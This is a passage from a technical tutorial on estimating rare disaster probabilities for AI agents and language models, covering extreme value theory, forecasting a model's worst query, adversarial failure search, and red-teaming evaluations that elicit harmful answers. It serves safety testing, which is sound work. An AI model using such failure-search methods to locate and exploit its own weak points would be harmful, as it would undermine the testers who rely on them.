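$$B(p, \hat p) = \int_{p}^{\hat p} (t - p)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-a}\, dt .$$

Larger values of a penalise underestimates more heavily, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With ε = 0, a = 0 gives half the ordinary squared error, a = 1.5 penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally, and a = 2 is the Itakura–Saito loss. For any a, the best report is still the true probability, so the loss doesn't reward deliberate exaggeration. At a = 2 the penalty for an estimate of zero is roughly p/ε, so reducing ε tenfold makes a method that returns zeros look about ten times worse.

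With a = 1.5, the splitting method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. With a = 2, which penalizes underestimates more heavily, the recombination method won because it tended to overestimate. The estimates were the same in both comparisons. A tester therefore has to decide how much worse an underestimate is before comparing estimators, and for a disaster that costs 1,000,000 against a budget of 10, a value of a above 1.5 is the natural choice.

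## Extrapolating from moderately high costs with extreme value theory

Importance sampling and splitting both need a simulator that the tester can control. Often the tester has only a list of episode costs, perhaps from deployed robots. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, can still use the costs that were high but not disastrous to estimate how often much higher ones should occur. Insurers and climate scientists use it in the same way to estimate how often losses and rainfall will exceed anything on record.

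### The theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan

Choose a threshold u and keep only the episodes that cost more than u. The amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the threshold is its excess, and the excesses have the distribution

$$F_u(y) = \mathbb{P}(C - u \le y \mid C > u) .$$

In the mid-1970s James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved that for a very wide class of cost distributions the excesses come to follow a single family of curves as the threshold rises. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

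$$G_{\xi,\sigma}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 + \dfrac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, & \xi \neq 0, \\[2mm] 1 - e^{-y/\sigma}, & \xi = 0. \end{cases}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. Let c* be the upper end of the cost distribution, which may be infinite. The theorem guarantees a scale σ(u) for each threshold such that

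$$\lim_{u \to c^*}\ \sup_{0 \le y < c^* - u} \big|F_u(y) - G_{\xi,\sigma(u)}(y)\big| = 0 .$$

The cost distribution must have a regular enough tail. Specifically, after subtracting one constant from the largest of n costs and dividing by another, both depending on n, the result must converge in distribution as n grows, to a limit that isn't concentrated at a single point. According to Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, essentially all commonly used distributions meet this condition. The robot's costs do not, because a fixed share of its episodes cost exactly the maximum of 1,000,000, so the largest cost in a large enough sample is almost certain to be that maximum.

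Fitting the curve to data also requires the episodes to be independent draws from one distribution, so the policy must not change while the tester collects them. The theorem holds only in the limit as the threshold u approaches the upper end, but a tester has to choose a finite threshold with enough episodes above it.

Finally, the theorem concerns the absolute gap between two curves, but extrapolation needs relative accuracy far out in the tail. Suppose the fitted curve puts 0.2 per cent of the excesses above some very high cost. If the curves can differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is a tiny absolute gap, the true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.4 per cent.

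### What the shape parameter means

If k of n episodes exceed u, the chance of exceeding u is about k/n. Multiplying by the GPD's tail gives the probability of any higher cost x:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > x) \approx \frac{k}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\xi (x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

The same approximation gives the average of the worst share α of episodes, provided that α is smaller than k/n:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{k}{n\alpha} .$$

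When ξ = 0, the formulas take their limiting forms and the excesses follow an exponential distribution, so each additional σ of cost divides the tail probability by e, about 2.7. When ξ > 0, the tail is heavy. For large excesses, doubling the excess divides the tail probability by about 2^(1/ξ), which is about 1,000 at ξ = 0.1 but only 4 at ξ = 0.5. When ξ < 0, the tail ends at a largest possible cost, u + σ/|ξ|.

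The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which is 1.4σ at ξ = 0.3, 10σ at ξ = 0.9, and infinite for ξ ≥ 1. When it is infinite, so are the expected cost and the CVaR at every α, and no policy with such a tail can meet either constraint at any finite budget. The variance is already infinite at ξ = 0.5. A finite sample always has a finite average, so plain sampling doesn't directly reveal an infinite mean, and its estimate jumps whenever a new record cost arrives.

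### A worked example

Suppose that a second robot, whose costs vary smoothly, runs for 10,000 episodes, and that 100 of them cost more than 100. No episode cost as much as 1,000, and the designer wants to know how often one would. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, set out the usual procedure, which they use inside a training algorithm:

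1. Choose a threshold. Here u = 100, so k/n is 0.01.
2. Subtract u from each higher cost to get the 100 excesses.
3. Fit ξ and σ to the excesses.
4. Put the fitted values into the formulas above.

The standard way to do step 3 is maximum likelihood, which finds the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. A quicker way matches the average Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses to those of the GPD:

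$$\hat\xi = \frac{S^2 - \bar Y^2}{2S^2}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \bar Y\,\frac{S^2 + \bar Y^2}{2S^2} .$$

If the excesses average 71.4 with a standard deviation of 113, fitting a generalized Pareto distribution by the method of moments gives a shape of ξ = 0.3 and a scale of σ = 50. This method has a serious flaw for safety work because its estimate of ξ is always below 0.5, so it can't detect a tail with infinite variance or an infinite mean.

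With the scale held at 50, the answer depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Chance of a cost above 1,000 | CVaR at α = 0.001 | CVaR at α = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 in 10 billion | 265 | 495 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 in 10 million | 299 | 708 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 in 100,000 | 408 | 1,825 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 632 | 6,325 |

Raising the shape parameter ξ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the chance of a cost above 1,000 about 300-fold, but only doubles the CVaR at α = 0.001, which corresponds to ten of the 10,000 episodes. Extrapolation is fairly safe just beyond the data but quickly becomes unreliable further out.

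One hundred excesses determine ξ only roughly. Troop and colleagues give the large-sample variance of the maximum likelihood estimate as (1 + ξ)²/k, so with ξ = 0.3 and k = 100 excesses the standard error is 0.13. Both 0.1 and 0.5 are about one and a half standard errors from 0.3, so the data are compatible with nearly the whole range in the table.

The true uncertainty is a little smaller than the table suggests, because a fit that overestimates ξ tends to underestimate σ, and the two errors partly cancel. Allowing for this, a 95 per cent interval around 2.1 in 100,000 runs from roughly 2 in a million to 2 in 10,000. Plain sampling gives almost the same upper limit without any assumption about the tail. With no cost above 1,000 observed in 10,000 episodes, the rule of three gives a limit of 3 in 10,000. The fit adds a central estimate and a lower limit, but both depend on the GPD being the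 right curve all the way to 1,000.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold leaves more excesses, which reduces the random error. Halving the standard error of ξ takes four times as many excesses, so with the same 10,000 episodes the designer would have to lower the threshold until the top 4 per cent of costs lay above it. But the GPD is accurate only high in the tail, and a low threshold includes ordinary episodes whose costs may follow a different distribution. This would bias the fit, and collecting more episodes at the same threshold wouldn't remove the bias.

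One check is whether estimates of ξ stay level as the threshold rises, because if the excesses above u follow a GPD, those above any higher threshold u′ follow one with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(u′ − u). Analysts often choose the threshold by looking for a level stretch on a plot of these estimates. In the example, however, raising the threshold from 100 to 200 leaves only about 21 excesses and increases the standard error to 0.28, so sampling noise could explain almost any change in the estimate.

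Davar and colleagues automate the choice of threshold because they need a new one at every training step. Their algorithm runs a goodness-of-fit test at a series of candidate thresholds and takes the lowest one at which the GPD fits acceptably. It also keeps ξ away from 1 so that the CVaR estimate doesn't grow without bound, and returns to plain averaging when no threshold fits. Restricting ξ makes training more stable, but it builds in the assumption that the expected cost is finite. A goodness-of-fit test can also only check the curve against the excesses in the sample, while the designer wants to use the curve beyond the highest recorded cost.

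Troop and colleagues correct the fit for its estimated bias, so they can use a lower threshold. They tested the method on simulated data from 15 heavy-tailed distributions, estimating the CVaR of the worst 0.2 per cent from samples of 5,000 to 50,000. Plain averaging would use only 10 to 100 of those values. The corrected fit had the lowest typical error in every case except a few at the smallest sample size.

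For most of the distributions, their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, but for one they did so only 73 per cent of the time, even with 50,000 samples. The tail of that distribution approaches the GPD slowly, so the algorithm set a high threshold, at about the top 4 per cent. That still left around 2,000 excesses, twenty times as many as in the worked example. All 15 distributions also have smooth tails that satisfy the theorem's conditions, and a designer can't be sure that the costs of a real system have either property.

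### When plain sampling needs fewer episodes

Ahn and colleagues asked how many samples it takes to estimate a tail probability within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, under different assumptions about the tail. The number is small if the designer knows the family of curves. For a probability p of one in a million, their formulas give fewer than 20,000 samples for a bell curve with an unknown mean and known variance, and about 150,000 for an exponential curve with an unknown rate, while plain sampling needs hundreds of millions. When the family is known, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/p or its square, because one or two parameters determine the whole tail and ordinary samples are enough to estimate them.

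The result depends on knowing which family of distributions the costs follow. Ahn and colleagues give an example with a sample mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal distribution fitted to these data gives a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, while a fitted generalized Pareto distribution gives a probability about 1,000 times higher.

Designers seldom know which family the cost distribution belongs to, and extreme value theory appeals to them because the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) should suit almost any tail. Ahn and colleagues found that this generality can require many samples. They drew samples from an exact GPD with ξ = 0.5, which removed any bias from the threshold, and fitted the curve with a widely used method. For probabilities of about one in a million or larger, the fit needed more samples than plain sampling did. They then tried a distribution whose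 tail only approaches a GPD. At a probability of about one in a million, the fitted estimate was not within 10 per cent of the true value at any threshold they tried, even with more than a billion samples. A billion plain samples would contain about 1,000 such events, which gives a standard error of about 3 per cent.

The finding on exact GPD data depends heavily on the fitting method. Ahn and colleagues estimated ξ with the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the highest values to a slightly lower one, and derived the scale from the sample mean. At ξ = 0.5 the variance is infinite, so the sample mean is erratic, and their proof for the GPD excludes this case. The variance formula for maximum likelihood implies that far fewer samples are needed, about 430,000 for a probability of one in a million. If only the top 1 per cent of samples follow the GPD, it implies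 about 15 million, still about 25 times fewer than plain sampling requires.

These numbers assume no bias, and Ahn and colleagues' other experiment shows how much bias can matter. Plain sampling becomes accurate for any distribution once the sample is large enough, but a GPD fit becomes accurate only if the threshold rises as the sample grows, which leaves it a shrinking share of the data. The GPD is therefore most useful when the designer has too few episodes for the event to appear in the sample and can accept an answer that may be ten times too high or too low. Ahn and colleagues conclude that plain sampling may be the most reliable choice for probabilities between one in 100 and one in 10,000, a range where researchers often use extreme value theory.

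### Forecasting a language model's worst query

A developer may test a language model on thousands of queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the worst of the queries after release from the test queries.

They don't wait for a failure. For each test query they calculate the probability p that the model's answer shows a particular undesired behaviour, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They then convert p into a score,

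$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p) ,$$

which rises without limit as p approaches 1. Their Gumbel-tail method (named after one of the limiting distributions for the largest value in a sample) assumes that the share S(ψ) of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0 .$$

This amounts to a GPD with ξ fixed at 0 and a scale of −1/a. It removes the uncertainty about ξ by assuming the answer, though for the score and not for the probability itself. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n should reach is then

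$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} .$$

For example, suppose that the slope a is −2 and that one query in 900 has a p of at least two in a billion, so −ln p is about 20. Going to one query in 90,000 adds ln(100)/2 = 2.3 to the score, which divides −ln p by 10, giving about 2. A model that looks safe on 900 queries can therefore have a query among 90,000 that succeeds about 14 per cent of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the slope. With a slope of −3 the probability would be about 1 per cent, and with −1.5 about 39 per cent.

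Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using queries written to draw out harmful information and system prompts that might lead a model to choose undesirable actions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main experiment on the worst query, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model.

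The average error in that experiment was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the forecasts are usually good but occasionally very bad, and a developer can't tell in advance which are which.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the true probability in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it in 72 per cent, and by larger amounts. Fitting only the highest scores is therefore better for safety than extrapolating from typical ones.

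*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the tendency to overestimate. With ten scores, the usual way of assigning a rarity to each one treats the highest scores as less rare than they typically are. The fitted line therefore climbs too fast on average, which makes the forecast too high even when the true tail is exactly straight. This bias could partly hide the underestimation that occurs when the true tail curves upwards.

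They also tested the forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, using 11 language models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The risk was the probability that the model's answer began with an offensive word. They made each forecast from 44 prompts and repeated it with 200 random draws for each deployment size. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size with the largest error, the highest true probability was 5 times the forecast for the most accurately forecast model and 246 times for the least. Forty-four prompts is far fewer than 900, so these results don't contradict the 86 per cent figure. But they show that forecasts on ordinary data can consistently underestimate the risk, and larger models were no easier to forecast.

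Angell and colleagues made forecasts of this type from their importance sampling estimates. They used a random 30 per cent of 7,725 queries (25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests) to forecast the worst of the remaining 70 per cent, so the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. A random split also places paraphrases of nearly every request in both sets, so the forecasts were not tested on unfamiliar kinds of request.

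Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, but only to deployments about 1,000 times the size of the test. They assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, although real attackers adapt to the model. Nobody has checked the method on billions of queries, because finding the true answer at that scale would take too much computation.

### Costs with a ceiling

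In the speed-limit tasks, the episode length caps the cost at 1,000, so the tail is bounded and ξ can't be above zero in the limit.

The threshold in a real test may be far below the ceiling, where costs can still look heavy-tailed. If the second robot had this ceiling, the fit with ξ = 0.3 would give a probability of 2.1 in 100,000 to costs above 1,000, which are impossible. The formula would also overestimate the CVaR at very small α. The designer can cut off the fitted curve at the known ceiling, but many bad episodes may still have a cost of exactly 1,000, because a robot that speeds at every step reaches that value. No GPD gives positive probability to a single value, and the theorem's regularity condition fails, as it does for the robot with the million-cost disaster.

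A fit can also imply a maximum cost that doesn't exist. With u = 100, σ = 50 and ξ = −0.1, the formula gives a maximum of 600. But with 100 excesses the standard error of ξ is about 0.09, so the data are also compatible with a ξ slightly above zero, which would mean there is no maximum.

### A disaster with a separate cause

Extrapolation needs moderately high costs between the ordinary ones and the disaster. In the robot example, there are none between 5 and 1,000,000. Even if the ordinary costs varied a little, they could not be used to predict the disaster. Suppose that the top 1 per cent of ordinary costs exceed 7.3, and that the excesses have a scale of 0.4. With a fairly heavy tail of ξ = 0.3, the estimated chance of a cost above a million would be about 3 in 10²², but the true chance is 1 in 100,000. To give the right probability, ξ would have to be about 2.25, which no sample of ordinary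 episodes would lead us to estimate and which would make the expected cost infinite.

If the sample does include the disaster, the fit overestimates the risk of high costs instead. With one cost of 1,000,000 among the 100 excesses, matching the average and variance as before gives ξ = 0.495 and σ = 5,050, which implies that about one episode in 120 costs more than 1,000. The true rate is one in 100,000, because only disasters cost that much. A single curve can't describe both the small variations in ordinary episodes and an event a million times larger.

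The same difficulty arises when costs have no visible gap. Suppose that gusts cause the second robot's high costs, with ξ = 0.1, and that a sensor fault also occurs in one episode in 100,000 and always costs more than 1,000. The overall tail is a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P}(C > x) = (1-q)\,\mathbb{P}(C > x \mid \text{no fault}) + q\,\mathbb{P}(C > x \mid \text{fault}), \qquad q = 0.00001 .$$

Nine out of ten tests of 10,000 episodes contain no fault. The designer then fits a GPD to the costs from gusts alone and estimates a 3.4 in 10 million chance that an episode costs more than 1,000. The true chance is about 30 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the fault. The gust costs could fit the GPD perfectly, so no goodness-of-fit test would reveal the error.

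This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the tail at thresholds high enough for the fault to matter. At a threshold of 600, the fault would account for about half the excesses. But only about two episodes in 100,000 cost more than 600, so collecting 100 excesses would take five million episodes. In that many episodes, the fault would appear about 50 times under plain sampling.

In one of two experiments that Schwarzer and Niekum built around this situation, an agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15 per cent of the layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts contains 0.15 of these on average, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. The forecast uses only layouts without traps, so it is too low. They note that a GPD fit would not help, since it would use no more information about the missing layouts than a straight line does. They instead suggest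 training the agent until its tail is easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training for higher return did. However, the method needs examples of the trap layouts during training.

Two distributions can provably be arbitrarily similar by a standard overall measure, such as the KL divergence, and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart once the deployment is large enough. So a small change between testing and use, such as a new group of users or a different floor, can greatly affect the rarest episodes while barely affecting ordinary ones. If an agent's behaviour in common situations carries little information about its behaviour in rare ones, no forecaster can predict the rare behaviour from common situations alone, so the tester first has to find an example of a rare one.

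## Searching for failures on purpose

In failure search, a tester runs the agent under the conditions most likely to make it fail and stops at the first disaster. This can take a few dozen episodes where plain sampling would take 100,000, but it only finds an example of a failure and doesn't estimate the probability of one.

### Three validation tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in black-box testing of systems such as cars and aircraft, where the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. As before, x is everything random about an episode, f(x) is its natural probability, and D is the set of episodes that end in disaster.

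| Task | What the tester wants |
|---|---|
| Falsification | any $x \in D$ |
| Most-likely failure analysis | $\arg\max_{x \in D} f(x)$ |
| Failure probability estimation | $p = \sum_{x \in D} f(x)$ |

The survey calls failure search falsification. The formula for falsification doesn't contain f, so finding a failure doesn't show how large p is. Suppose a tester blows a million different gusts at the robot, one for each combination of strength and direction, and exactly one causes the disaster. The disaster probability isn't one in a million, because the tester tried every gust equally often and real gusts aren't equally common. The search would give the same result on an exposed roof and in a closed warehouse. But on the roof, that gust might blow in one episode out of 100, and the disaster would add 10,000 to the expected cost. In the warehouse, it might blow in one episode out of a trillion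 and add 0.000001.

A failure becomes informative once the tester knows how often its conditions arise. If they occur naturally in a share m of episodes and always cause the disaster, then p is at least m, and the robot's expected cost is at least about 5 + 1,000,000m. That exceeds the budget of 10 when m is more than one in 200,000. The tester can therefore show from a single well-chosen episode that the robot is over budget, but can't show that it is within budget by finding any number of failures, because others may remain.

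The probability of the most likely failure is also a poor guide to p, because p adds up the probabilities of all failures. In the humanoid task of Uesato and colleagues, each episode starts from one of about 60 million poses. The median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so if the poses are equally likely, at least 545 of them can lead to a fall. The probability of a fall from any particular pose is then at most one in 60 million, at least 545 times smaller than the overall probability of a fall.

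### An opponent rewarded for likely failures

Like splitting, most search methods need a score for how close an episode came to disaster, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. An optimisation program can adjust the whole sequence of disturbances to improve the score, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by training an opponent to choose each disturbance based on the current state, as in the grid world of Xu and colleagues.

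Adaptive stress testing is a method of this kind that looks for the most likely failure. The opponent's reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system has failed,} \\ -\lambda & \text{if the episode ends without a failure,} \\ \log f(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t the state. (The survey writes this as a cost to minimise, but its printed formula lacks the minus sign that the logarithm then needs.) The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Of two sequences that both cause a failure, the opponent therefore earns more from the one that is more likely to occur naturally.

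For example, suppose an episode has ten steps, and each step is calm with probability 0.9, has a weak gust with probability 0.09 and has a strong gust with probability 0.01. The robot fails after two strong gusts in a row or five weak ones in a row. The opponent's reward is 2 ln 0.01 = −9.2 for two strong gusts at the start and −12.0 for five weak ones. Its reward for ten calm steps is −1.05 − λ, so causing a failure gives it more reward only if the penalty λ is above about 8.2.

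With a large enough λ, the opponent's best strategy is to send two strong gusts, and once it has learned this, it gains nothing by trying anything else. But under natural conditions, weak gusts cause the disaster in about 3.3 of every 100,000 episodes, which adds 33 to the expected cost. If the designer trains the robot to withstand strong gusts and then stops testing, the robot's expected cost will still be far over budget.

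According to Delecki and colleagues, the general drawback of falsification methods, including adaptive stress testing, is that they tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. The tester can repeat the search after each repair, or add a reward term that favours unexplored conditions, as the survey suggests. The search can also find unrealistic failures, because an opponent that controls other cars can always cause a crash by driving into the test car. The log-probability term discourages this, and some researchers also penalise the opponent for breaking traffic rules.

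### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues' tests recorded only whether an agent failed, not how close it came to failing. The finished agents failed so rarely that a search method would have had almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers learned from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed much more often.

They trained a neural network to estimate

$$v(x) = \mathbb{P}(\text{failure} \mid \text{the episode starts from } x) ,$$

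which they call the failure probability predictor. Here x is only the part of the episode that the tester can set, such as the humanoid's starting pose, and everything else remains random. The training data came free, because the developers had already run the episodes to train the agent. Each example consisted of a starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions in order to explore, and whether it failed. Uesato and colleagues left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often, and kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid. To predict failures of the finished agent, they give the network the settings for the end of training.

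They use a simplified case to explain why this can work. In it, the failure probability is a product g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard the starting condition x is and h measures how weak version θ of the agent is. If a weak version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples for learning g. The network will probably estimate h poorly for the final agent, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of starting conditions doesn't change.

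The search rule is simple:

1. Draw a large number of starting conditions from the natural distribution (10,000 poses for the humanoid).
2. Run one episode from the condition with the highest predicted failure probability.
3. If the agent doesn't fail, repeat with a fresh draw.

Drawing new starting conditions keeps the search from getting stuck on the one the predictor ranks highest, which may be harmless if the predictor is imperfect. With a perfect predictor, the fastest search would run the single worst starting condition repeatedly.

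Uesato and colleagues tested the rule on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall. For the car, the starting condition is the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers, and the search draws 1,000 tracks at a time. The table shows the average number of episodes to the first failure. Each entry is the median over five trained agents, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Plain sampling | Search with the predictor | Reduction |
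|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The reduction in running time was smaller because training the predictor takes time too. With training included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

The humanoid search scored about 330,000 poses to find one fall and ran 33 of them. Plain sampling would have found about three falls in 330,000 episodes, so the search found about a third as many falls while running one pose in 10,000. The advantage held when the number of poses per draw changed. With 1,000 poses per draw instead of 10,000, the median number of episodes needed to find a fall rose from 33 to 173, still over 600 times fewer than plain sampling. With 100,000 poses per draw, it dropped to 11.

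All this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its earlier versions.

### Turning the search into an estimate

The episodes from the search rule don't give p, but the predictor can also supply a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The ideal proposal described earlier produces only disasters, which is impossible here because the tester controls only the starting condition. Uesato and colleagues therefore worked out the best proposal g over starting conditions. Since an episode from x fails with probability v(x), the average squared term in the estimate is

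$$\sum_x \frac{f(x)^2\, v(x)}{g(x)} \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_x f(x)\sqrt{v(x)}\Big)^2 ,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when

$$g(x) \propto f(x)\sqrt{v(x)} ,$$

so the best proposal multiplies the natural probability of each condition by the square root of its failure probability. If the starting condition fully determines the outcome, v is always 0 or 1, and the formula gives the earlier ideal.

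Sampling in proportion to v itself can be no better than plain sampling. If every starting condition has some chance of failure, putting g = fv/p into the left-hand side gives p, the same as plain sampling. This happens because the proposal almost never starts from conditions that look safe, so the rare failures there have enormous weights.

Suppose one pose in 1,000 is hard and leads to a fall 1 per cent of the time, while the rest are easy and lead to a fall once in 100 million episodes, so p is about 0.00001. Under the square-root rule, half of the episodes start from hard poses, and the tester needs about 250 times fewer episodes than with plain sampling for the same standard error. Under the proportional rule, only one episode in 1,000 starts from an easy pose. A practical run would never contain a fall from an easy pose, so the estimate would omit those falls. They make up only a thousandth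 of p here, but the tester can't know that in advance.

To sample from the square-root proposal, the tester draws a condition from the natural distribution and accepts it with probability √v̂(x), where v̂ is the predictor's estimate. If the agent fails in an accepted condition, the tester weights that failure by Z/√v̂(x). Z is the average of √v̂ over many natural conditions, which the tester can calculate without running the agent. Because the estimate uses real outcomes, an inaccurate predictor makes it noisier but not biased, provided v̂ is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

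Estimating the failure rate within a factor of three at 95 per cent confidence took 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 for plain sampling. For the humanoid it took 15,000, compared with 510,000. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are far smaller than the 198 and 3,100 for finding one failure, because estimating the rate requires sampling every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among the 50 humanoid policies that were hard to tell apart by plain sampling, and the chosen policy was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling.

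They argue that these results also show good coverage, since the variance would explode if the proposal greatly under-sampled some failures. The true variance would, but the variance estimated from a run that misses a route would not, as in the two-route example. Comparing the estimates with millions of plain episodes gives better evidence, but it only checks that they agree within a factor of three. If the predictor missed a third of all falls, the estimate would be two-thirds of the true rate and would still pass. The comparison rules out a missing route that causes most of the falls, but not a smaller one.

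Two features of the method reduce the risk. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate failure probabilities, and the humanoid version is designed to give higher estimates for poses unlike any in its training data. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running plain sampling alongside the method and using the plain-sampling estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the number of episodes. But if plain sampling finds none, the tester still has to rely on the predictor.

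### Deciding where to test next

A tester may have no weaker versions of the agent to learn from. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, build a predictor from the tests themselves and use it for all three validation tasks. Their predictor is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction for every untested condition and a measure of its uncertainty. In each round they run three new tests:

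- one where the model is most uncertain;
- one on the predicted boundary between safe conditions and failures;
- one drawn from the natural distribution within the predicted failure region.

When choosing conditions based on uncertainty or the boundary, the tester favours naturally likely ones at first, but less so in later rounds. At the end, the tester has a list of real failures, the most likely of those failures, and a model for calculating p.

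Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images from an aircraft. They used a flight simulator to produce images at different angles of approach and distances to the runway, and counted a missed runway as a failure. They reported that the method was already supporting the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US aviation regulator. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method was more accurate than plain sampling and used far fewer tests.

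If the system always gives the same result under the same conditions, Moss and colleagues, unlike Uesato and colleagues, calculate p from the model's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points, not from real outcomes. A failure region that no test has hit and that the model predicts is safe therefore contributes nothing to p, and no importance weight can correct this on average. The method is also hard to extend to many conditions. A grid with 500 values per condition has 250,000 points for two conditions but about 10³² for the twelve numbers that describe a racing track.

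Testers of language models have to decide how often to repeat each prompt as well as which prompts to try. Angell and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for searching over inputs while ignoring the randomness of the model's answers. If a prompt produces five harmless answers out of five, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is still 45 per cent.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures such short tests miss. They sampled five answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. No failure appeared for 4,923 of the prompts, but 790 of those prompts produced at least one failure in a separate run with 150 answers each. The overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough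 to measure the average rate, but not to identify the prompts that could cause unsafe answers.

They then trained a model on the five-answer results to predict, from the wording and meaning of each prompt, which of the apparently safe prompts deserved more testing. For Qwen, the top-ranked 10 per cent of prompts contained 25.4 per cent of the hidden failures, where a random choice would be expected to contain 10 per cent. For Gemma 3n E4B, the second model tested, the figure was 18.7 per cent. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed worked almost as well on Qwen. This resembles learning from weaker agents, because both methods use common failures to locate rare ones. But the gain is far smaller, and a tester who retested only the top-ranked 10 per cent would have missed three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures.

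Some of the hidden failures may also be mistakes by the automated judge, which agreed with a human rater on 80 per cent of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, about 14 per cent of perfectly safe prompts would have at least one false failure in 150 answers, close to the 16 per cent found for Qwen. Gemma's figure was only 3.8 per cent, so the judge can't have been wrong that often on Gemma's answers, but its error rate on Qwen's could be different.

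### What an unsuccessful search proves

Developers often report that they searched hard for failures and found none. To conclude from this that the system is safe, they need an argument like the following:

1. The search ran many tests and found no failure.
2. If the failure probability were above some limit, a search like this one would almost certainly have found a failure.
3. Therefore the failure probability is probably below that limit.

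The conclusion depends on the second premise. Corso and colleagues write in their survey that testers deem a system safe if they find no failure after adequate exploration, and calling the exploration "adequate" assumes that premise. With plain sampling, the premise follows from a formula, because the chance of missing the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ whatever the failure looks like. A search does not sample from the natural distribution, so the formula no longer applies and the tester needs other evidence for the premise.

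The premise can fail if the simulator cannot produce the failure, the search never reaches the conditions that cause it, or the check that labels episodes misses it. The search is the hardest of these to judge. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 episodes of the humanoid search on a new agent without a fall. If the search is 3,100 times as efficient as plain sampling on this agent too, the result is equivalent to about three million clean episodes, and by the rule of three, falls are rarer than about one in a million. But if the new agent falls from poses that its weaker versions handled well, the predictor ranks those poses low and the search avoids them. The 1,000 episodes then give almost no evidence about how often the agent falls, and even the bound of 3/1,000 fails because the poses don't come from the natural distribution.

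In one experiment, Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to the predictor: they reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, beginning with the most recent. For the median humanoid agent, this found a fall in about 10,000 episodes, one-eleventh as many as plain sampling needed. But for one of the five agents, the search tried every such pose without finding a fall, although all five agents fell in the longer plain tests. An agent can learn to handle the poses it fell from in training and still fall from others.

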